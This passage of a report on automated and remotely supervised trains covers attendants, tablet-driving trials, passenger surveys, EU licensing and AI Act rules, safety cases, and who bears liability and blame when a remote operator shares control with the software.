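Naumann and Dreßler see clear advantages in keeping the attendant. Some faults need a person on site, and if the remote operator cannot solve the problem, technicians have to travel to the train, possibly from far away. With extra training, the attendant could also drive the train from a tablet when the automation fails, a role they call *train attendant plus*. They expect GoA4 first on short trips without passengers, such as shunting or running from a siding to the first station.

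Naumann and Brandenburger also think GoA3 may be a better choice than GoA2, because GoA2 adds little capacity and, in their experiments, worsened drivers' workload, fatigue and performance. This supports removing the driver from the cab, but it does not show that a train needs an attendant.

The case for GoA4 rests on cost and flexibility. Funke and colleagues write that railways pay drivers to travel between trains, struggle to replace an ageing workforce, and cannot easily change their plans when no driver is available. Some of these problems would remain with an attendant on every train, because a railway would still have to find an attendant to add a late train at short notice.

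The savings from GoA3 depend on which staff a train has today. If it has a driver and a conductor, the conductor can become the attendant and the railway no longer needs a driver on board. If it has only a driver, GoA3 replaces the driver with an attendant and adds part of a remote operator's time. An attendant may need less training than a driver, but only GoA4 can reduce the number of staff on these trains.

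Attendants are most valuable when many trains stop at once. If a software fault stops 20 trains, 20 attendants with tablets could start moving them within minutes, if the tablets and manual controls still work. A single remote operator would need four hours. Attendants could also handle some ordinary calls, so each remote operator could cover more trains. The cost comparison should therefore weigh the attendants' wages against the larger control room and longer delays under GoA4.

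The argument is different for freight trains because they have no passengers to look after. Funke and colleagues treat remote driving as an essential fallback for GoA4 freight trains, and want both systems ready at the same time. The fallback can be simpler than normal operation, since the operator may only need to drive slowly to the next depot and clear the line. Someone would still have to travel to the train to deal with a damaged brake or shifted load.

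### Driving a train from a tablet

The German project ARTE tested whether a tablet could serve as this fallback. Naumann and Adam report three tests with 36 participants in total. The developers adapted an app for controlling model trains, with one lever for power, one for the brakes, and video from the front of the train.

Thirteen people first used the app to drive a model train from another room. Another 13 then drove a real diesel train on a test track in Salzgitter from the cab, the passenger compartment, beside the track, and a control room about a kilometre away. From beside the track, they moved the train about 80 metres and lined up its first door with a step. From the other positions, they had to hold speeds of 10 and 25 km/h and stop at a marked point. Finally, ten drivers and attendants drove on a public line between Northeim and Bodenfelde at up to 40 km/h, first from the cab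 and then from the passenger compartment. Each covered seven kilometres twice.

Participants rated the tablet's usability at about 62 out of 100 on or beside the train at the test track, 60 in the control room and 65 on the public line. Naumann and Adam consider the test-track scores medium to good. On a workload scale where 100 is ideal, participants scored 110 in the control room and 103 to 105 on or beside the train at the test track. They scored about 84 on the public line, probably because less happened on the longer runs.

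The control room scored worst mainly because the video was late or interrupted. In the passenger compartment, participants lost the view of the track but still felt the train move. The results support having an attendant who can take over, at least at low speed. They are weaker evidence against remote driving from a control room in general, since a better video link might have improved its score. Everyone completed the tasks in the same order, so practice may have affected the comparison.

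The public-line test did not include the control room, so ARTE tested the GoA3 fallback on a real railway but the fallback GoA4 needs only on a closed track. The GoA3 result is also limited because the participants knew they would be driving. An attendant who has spent months helping passengers might find it much harder to take over after a sudden stop.

### What passengers prefer

In the *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 519 people from 23 European countries about automated trains. They described the grades of automation and asked which respondents would find most acceptable.

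| Grade | Staff on board | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver controls the train | 10% |
| GoA2 | Driver supervises the automation | 36% |
| GoA3 | Attendant, no driver | 47% |
| GoA4 | None needed | 7% |

The researchers concluded from the last figure that only 7 per cent accept trains without staff, but the true share may be higher because respondents could choose only one grade. Someone who chose GoA3 might still be willing to ride a GoA4 train. In another question, 53 per cent did not mind whether a human or a machine drove, 35 per cent preferred a human and 12 per cent preferred a machine. The survey shows a strong preference for staff on board, but not how many passengers would refuse to travel without them.

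The sample does not represent European passengers well either. The researchers found some participants through social media and paid others €1.50 through a commercial panel. Men made up 61 per cent, and almost half of the respondents came from southern Europe. About a third used trains less than once a month and another tenth had not taken one in the past year.

Still, the preference for staff agrees with earlier studies that Lo and colleagues review, in which passengers worried about facing an assault or a medical emergency alone and did not trust remote staff to help. In the new survey, people who were more willing to accept remote assistance were also more likely to support autonomous trains. Respondents rated longer operating hours and more frequent trains, both of which GoA4 might make cheaper to provide, as the most important benefits, just ahead of lower fares.

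Good remote assistance might reconcile these wishes, but it takes up operators' time. Suppose each train produces four three-minute passenger calls in an 8-hour shift, in addition to its one technical call. This doubles the work per train from 12 minutes to 24. An operator with 20 trains would go from being busy half the time to all the time, and the queue would keep growing. A GoA4 railway would probably need separate staff to answer passengers, and should count them when it compares its costs with those of keeping attendants on the trains.

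## Who is responsible when control is shared?

A remote operator who covers 20 trains cannot watch them all at once, so the railway must decide in advance what the operator is responsible for. Suppose a self-driving train hits a track worker at 80 km/h while its video is showing at the operator's desk. An accident investigator will ask who should have braked. A safety regulator will ask who showed, before the train entered service, that the arrangement was safe. The worker's family, and perhaps a prosecutor, will ask who is liable.

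The duty to act, the duty to demonstrate safety, and liability can fall on different parties. The duty to act passes from person to person as control changes hands, and while software is driving, nobody may have that duty, since a computer has no legal duties. Companies have the duty to demonstrate safety, whoever is driving. Liability can also be divided, since a railway may pay the compensation while one of its employees stands trial.

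### What European railways must show

The European Union's 2016 Safety Directive makes railway undertakings (the companies that run trains) and infrastructure managers responsible for the safe operation of their own parts of the system. Each needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. *Revision of Directive 2007/59/EC on the Certification of Train Drivers* (2026), a position paper by the infrastructure managers' association EIM, describes this as a duty to identify, assess and control operational risks.

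A company that wants to take the driver off a train must also follow the EU's common method for assessing the risk of a significant change. The company lists the hazards, then justifies each remaining risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. An independent body checks the assessment. Few codes cover remotely supervised main-line trains, and there is no long record to compare them with, so much of the justification has to rest on estimates.

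The remote operation centre might belong to the manufacturer or a specialist firm instead of the railway. The European Union's Train Drivers Directive, *Directive 2007/59/EC* (2007), already deals with hired drivers. According to its recitals, the railway that contracts them is responsible for ensuring that they hold the right documents, and a driver's certificate does not relieve the railway of its responsibility for safety. By the same logic, a railway that outsourced remote supervision would still be responsible for safety.

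### Does a remote operator need a train driver's licence?

Under the directive, a driver needs a licence, which shows that they meet minimum medical, educational and professional conditions. They also need one or more certificates listing the lines they may drive on and the types of train they may drive.

The directive defines a train driver as a person able and authorised to drive trains "in an autonomous, responsible and safe manner". The definition does not mention a cab, although the drafters specified a location when they wanted one, defining "other crew members" as staff on board the train. On a plain reading, a remote operator who controls the power and brakes is therefore a train driver and needs both documents.

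Other parts of the directive assume that there is a cab. For example, if a driver lacks the certificate for a diversion route, a second driver who has it may sit next to them. CER's *Train Drivers' Directive* (2026), a position paper by the association of European railway companies, assumes that the rules apply only where a driver has to be in the cab. It leaves open what qualifications control-centre staff should have at GoA4.

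The plain reading is more convincing for remote drivers than for operators who only monitor a train and can brake it, because someone who moves a train over a video link does what the definition describes. Railways can avoid the uncertainty by employing licensed drivers as remote operators, but then they can't recruit from a wider pool.

The directive also lets countries exempt drivers who work only on metros, light rail, separate local networks or private freight lines, so many of the railways that already run driverless trains could fall outside it. The list of exemptions does not include depots.

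If the rules do apply, they limit how widely a remote operation centre can share its work. An operator would need certificates for every type of train and every part of the network from which a call might come. A large pool of operators shortens the wait for help only if whoever is free is legally allowed to take the call.

### The revision of the licensing rules

Trackopedia's *EC plans regulation on Train Drivers Directive from 2026* reports that the European Commission planned to propose new rules in the second quarter of 2026, as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. In June, EIM was still waiting for the proposal.

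CER wants the Commission to study remote operation before regulating it, because the technology varies widely and is changing fast. That concern is reasonable for detailed training requirements. But CER also notes that the Commission wants a framework that will last 10 to 15 years, so excluding remote operators now could leave their status unclear until the late 2030s. The legislators could state now that remote driving counts as driving and set the training requirements later.

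CER wrote some of its other proposals for drivers, but they would also affect remote operators. It would test route knowledge only after a driver has been away from a route for more than three years. The proposal does not specify whether an operator who watches a route on screen every day but never drives it counts as being away. CER recognises that drivers of automated trains may lose their skills, and suggests more simulator training. It would also review the medical requirements if control-centre staff take on additional tasks.

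CER opposes any technical connection between trains and driver qualification databases, for safety reasons. This conflicts with the European use cases for remote driving, in which the train checks the operator's competence before handing over control. A fault in such a database could lock a qualified operator out of a stranded train, but dropping the check would remove a safeguard against honest mistakes.

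EIM proposes that two people share the knowledge required of a driver on track-maintenance machines. One would hold the certificate for the machine, and the other, sitting alongside, would hold the certificate for the line. The current rules allow a second driver to supply missing knowledge of the line only in exceptional cases, such as disruption. EIM does not propose this arrangement for remote driving, but it would suit GoA3, where an attendant could know the train and the remote operator the route. For subcontractors' staff, EIM would require the infrastructure manager to accept full responsibility for the run. A remote version would need a similar rule for when the attendant and operator disagree.

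The unions' published position is much more general and concerns the certification of drivers, not remote driving. In a joint statement, the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) and CER insist that safety must be key in the revision of the directive and that the new rules must be practical. The directive originated in their January 2004 agreement on a European drivers' licence. ETF describes a later joint recommendation as a way to protect safety, efficiency and workers' health. CER made its call to study automation first on behalf of the employers alone.

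### Does the AI Act require human oversight of trains?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to make high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. These tasks are much like those of a remote train operator, but the article does not apply directly to trains.

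An AI system counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Obstacle detection that triggers a train's brakes would probably qualify. In a recital to the 2026 amendment, the EU explains that only AI that could harm people or property should count as a safety component, which would still cover obstacle detection.

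The consequences depend on which law governs the product. Annex I of the Act divides these laws into two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts, the Council of the EU explains that the Act applies together with the product law. Section B lists the rail interoperability directive, 2016/797, along with laws on aircraft, ships and road vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts these products from almost all of the Act.

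The 2024 text of the AI Act, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, applied only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 to Section B products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, changed the list to Article 6(1), a new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112. Articles 57 to 59, which cover supervised test environments called sandboxes, apply only where the product law has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Neither the old list nor the new one includes Article 14.

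The AI Act's human oversight requirement, Article 14, can still affect trains indirectly. Articles 102 to 109 insert a clause into each of the product laws. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows the clause for farm vehicles, which requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Article 106 adds a similar clause to the rail directive, so future technical specifications for trains could include a version of Article 14. But "take into account" gives the Commission plenty of discretion, and a railway has nothing to comply with until those specifications exist.

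For now, the duty to make a remote operator's supervision effective comes from railway safety law rather than Article 14. The difference matters less than it may seem if safety authorities ask the right questions, but Article 14 would have made the issue plain. A design that gives a person one second to correct a signal reading would be hard to defend as effective oversight.

### How other regulators define the job

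The US Federal Railroad Administration requires anyone who moves a locomotive to be certified as a locomotive engineer, regardless of where they sit, with narrow exceptions such as movements in repair areas. It has applied this rule to yard staff who drive locomotives with a portable transmitter. Those staff stand near the train and can see the track, so their case is only a partial precedent for someone at a desk 100 kilometres away.

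Australia's Rail Safety National Law is broader than the European rules, which leave unclear whether they cover an operator who can only brake. The Australian law covers any work that can control or affect the movement of trains, which should include that operator's work. A company cannot transfer its safety duty, and several parties can hold the same duty. A mining company therefore remains responsible for the safety of its driverless trains after it appoints a controller, and the controller must also take reasonable care. This closes gaps in responsibility between the parties, but it does not settle how much blame each should bear when something goes wrong.

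German road law has moved faster. A new ordinance allows remote driving that previously needed individual exemptions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it treats the remote operator as equivalent to a driver in the vehicle. This makes it clear to the police and courts who must follow the traffic rules. The arrangement is fair only if the operator can do what a driver can, and the railway trials found large differences in what the two can see.

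### Hazard analysis with a human in the system

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hunter and colleagues propose a method called SACRED for building a first version while an autonomous railway is still on paper. They developed it with support from Siemens Mobility, using a hypothetical GoA4 suburban railway in Berlin as their example. It has seven steps:

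1. **Concept.** Turn the idea into a model of the route and the conditions the train will meet.
2. **Hazards.** List what could go wrong, separating physical hazards from digital ones, which arise in the computer's picture of the world.
3. **Requirements.** Check the list against accident reports and interviews with drivers, and work out the best response to each hazard.
4. **Classification.** Rank the hazards by how critical they are. If new ones have appeared, update the model and repeat steps 2 and 3.
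5. **Failure management.** Plan what happens when the system misses a critical hazard or responds wrongly, and how to learn from it.
6. **Design.** Compare what the system needs with what current technology can do.
7. **Safe operating concept.** Set out the limits within which the train may run, and revise them as evidence comes in.

For a person standing on the track, the physical hazard is the collision, and a digital hazard is a camera that detects the person too late. The remote operator would normally come in at step 5. At step 6, designers compare the response they need with the equipment they have, which should keep them from relying on the operator too readily. Because the Dutch camera has a range of 50 metres, the safe operating concept would have to include a low speed limit or another form of protection.

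SACRED helps designers find where a system depends on a human, but it provides no way to calculate how reliable that human is. Hunter and colleagues introduce the method without applying it to a working railway, so there is no evidence yet that it finds hazards older methods miss.

The same York group developed part of it further in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025). A *milestone* is a cue on a particular route that should change how the train drives. The edge of a platform, for example, is a cue to switch from cruising to approaching a station. The researchers argue that because tracks and signals stay in place, engineers can analyse safety route by route, much as drivers learn each route before driving it.

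They tested the idea in OpenBVE, a train simulator, with 25 runs from Swalwell Junction to Newcastle in England. A program had to predict the next use of the power or brake controls from readings such as speed, speed limit and signals. A railway professional who knew the route decided how much each reading should count in each driving state. The program then chose the control input *I* with the highest value of

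*P*(*I*) × the product of *P*(*o* | *I*)^*w* over all readings *o*

*P*(*I*) is how common the input is, and *P*(*o* | *I*) is how likely a reading is when a driver makes that input. The weight *w* is 0 for a reading that should not count, 1 for a reading of normal importance and more than 1 for a reading of extra importance. During cruising, speed had a weight of 1.5 and acceleration only 0.1.

With these weights, accuracy during cruising rose from 65–75 per cent to about 80 per cent, and to about 90 per cent when the program also knew the previous inputs. Across most states, the weights alone added about five percentage points. The team had tuned them for this route, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Even predicting 90 per cent of inputs correctly is far from enough to drive safely.

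The human expert in this system sets the weights months before the train runs and never touches the controls. If a badly chosen weight later contributed to an accident, investigators who looked only at who was at the desk would miss the expert's role.

The York group also reports that, by the British standard, drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, or from 220 to 440 metres away at 125 mph. When the researchers trained a standard detector on a public railway dataset and tested it on signals 400 metres away, it found none. The Dutch software, which left about one second at 125 km/h, would fall short of the British standard by a factor of at least three, even before allowing for a remote operator's delay.

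### How much credit for the remote operator?

Designers will want to argue that the operator catches some of the software's failures. How much credit this deserves depends on a chain of events: the link and the picture must work, the operator must notice the problem, and there must be time to act. If the probability of each, given the ones before it, is *L*, *N* and *T*, the operator prevents a fraction

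*c* = *L* × *N* × *T*

of the accidents that the software would otherwise cause. Suppose the link works 99 per cent of the time, the operator notices nine problems in ten, and half of those leave enough time. Then *c* is about 0.45, so the operator prevents fewer than half of the accidents despite being alert and well connected.

Overestimating how often the operator will catch failures can weaken the rest of the system. For technical functions whose failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, European rules set a target of at most one failure in a billion operating hours. If designers assume that the operator will catch nine failures in ten, they may argue that one failure in 100 million hours is good enough. If the operator has no time to catch any, accidents will be ten times as frequent as predicted in the safety case.

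The operator and the software can also fail together. A dirty lens may hide the same person from both, in which case *N* is close to zero exactly when the software needs help. A safety case must also subtract the new dangers that a remote operator introduces, such as a command sent to the wrong train.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators succeed at least 90 per cent of the time, researchers need at least 29 tests with no failures. For a 99 per cent success rate, they need 299. The team did not report the number of Dutch takeover tests, so those tests cannot support either rate.

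A safety case can give much more credit for work on a stopped train, where *T* is close to 1, though *N* still depends on how reliably operators find the cause.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes partial from conditional autonomy by what designers assume about people. Under partial autonomy, the human must watch constantly and be ready to step in immediately. Under conditional autonomy, the human may safely look away but must respond to a request. The Dutch remotely supervised GoA2 mode required constant watching, whereas a safety case for on-call operators can rely only on their responding when asked.

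The York group points out that the main European railway software standards also give regulators no concrete way to approve machine learning in train control. This makes it tempting to put a person in the loop as a substitute for evidence about the software.

### Who pays after an accident?

Under EU passenger-rights rules, the railway company is liable for passenger deaths and injuries in accidents that arise from running the railway, with limited exceptions, such as outside events it could not have avoided. It is also responsible for its employees and contractors. An injured passenger therefore need not prove whether the software or the remote operator made the mistake. People outside the train rely on national law, which in some countries, including Germany, also makes the railway liable without proof of fault.

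A railway that compensates injured people may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Injured people will also be able to claim directly against the manufacturer, because the EU's new product liability rules expressly treat software as a product. The rules apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, and claimants have to prove a defect but not negligence.

This leaves open who faces prosecution, dismissal or public blame. Prosecutors usually look for a person who acted carelessly, and the remote operator is the easiest to identify.

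### The nearest human as a crumple zone

In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones," the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because the blame they absorb protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She found that public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had shaped those mistakes.

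It is widely assumed that the human becomes responsible when automation fails. Fisher and colleagues, for example, write that when a self-driving car meets a dangerous failure or dilemma, "responsibility is transferred to the human". This may be correct as a description of current practice, but as a principle it is unfair whenever the human is given responsibility without the time or the means to act.

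In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had relied on the driver for emergency braking and had supervised its drivers poorly, which supports the argument that human supervisors can be blamed for a company's failures. But the driver had also been looking at a phone, so the blame was not entirely misplaced.

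The time limits from the railway trials help to separate the fair cases from the unfair ones.

| Situation | What the operator has | What the operator could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Software confidently misreads a signal at 125 km/h | About 1 second | Almost nothing |
| Camera first detects a person 50 m ahead at 80 km/h | About 2 seconds, too little to stop | Almost nothing |
| ATO does not start braking from 80 km/h | About 1 to 6 seconds, including delays | Braking promptly, if the desk shows when ATO should start |
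| The link fails during remote driving | No control until it returns | Nothing that happens after the failure |
| The train has stopped and asks for help | Usually minutes | Finding the cause before driving on |

Elish's argument holds for the fast events, which are also the most likely to kill someone. It is weaker when the train has stopped, because an operator who then drives on without checking has made a real choice.

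Railway accidents already show something like this pattern. After the Kuala Lumpur collision, blame fell first on the driver and the control centre, and only later on the company's track maintenance. At Rio Tinto, the Mining and Energy Union resisted a similar focus on one controller.

### Can clear rules prevent it?

One reply is that the crumple zone results from vague roles and missing records, and that a railway can fix both by specifying what the operator must watch in each mode, recording who has control at every moment, and holding the company responsible for everything else.

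British proposals for remotely driven road vehicles show how responsibility might be divided. The Law Commission (2023), which reviews the law of England and Wales, consulted on licences for companies that drive vehicles remotely. The scheme included a safety case, a duty of candour towards the regulator, and immunity for individual drivers in matters outside their control. The Commission's *Advice to Government on Remote Driving* discusses dangers including lost connections, poor situational awareness and drivers' sense of detachment. According to Out-Law News, companies could face sanctions or prosecution after a collision, and insurers would compensate victims automatically.

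Immunity is the most direct way to protect operators from blame for failures they could not control (the "moral crumple zone"), but its value depends on proving what was outside the operator's control. The company holds most of that evidence and may prefer to blame an employee, which is why the duty of candour matters. Investigators should also be able to obtain the records without the company's cooperation.

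European developers have defined many of the functions needed for records of who controls a train. The list that Funke and colleagues use includes granting, refusing and releasing control, reporting the status of each request, and checking that the remote driver is alert. In their example of a phased introduction, however, trains are moved remotely in depots before most of these functions are available. A depot collision could then leave investigators arguing over who had control. It would be better to introduce the record with the first remote movement.

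The record also has to show what the operator could see. A log may show when the software displayed a wrong signal reading, but the video could have reached the desk a second later. If the clocks on the train and at the desk differ by one second, nobody can tell whether an operator with one second to respond was slow or had no time to act. Fisher and colleagues add that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A train that speeds because its map has the wrong limit needs a different fix from one that ignores the right limit.

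Such measures can protect an operator after an accident, but they don't give the operator more time to react. A railway could write a clear rule that the operator must correct every misread signal at 125 km/h, and the log would record each failure even if no one could have reacted in time. Clear roles prevent unfair blame only if the railway first tests whether people can perform them. Where they can't, the railway has to slow the train, improve the software or keep a driver in the cab, and it should be held responsible for the accident if it does none of these.
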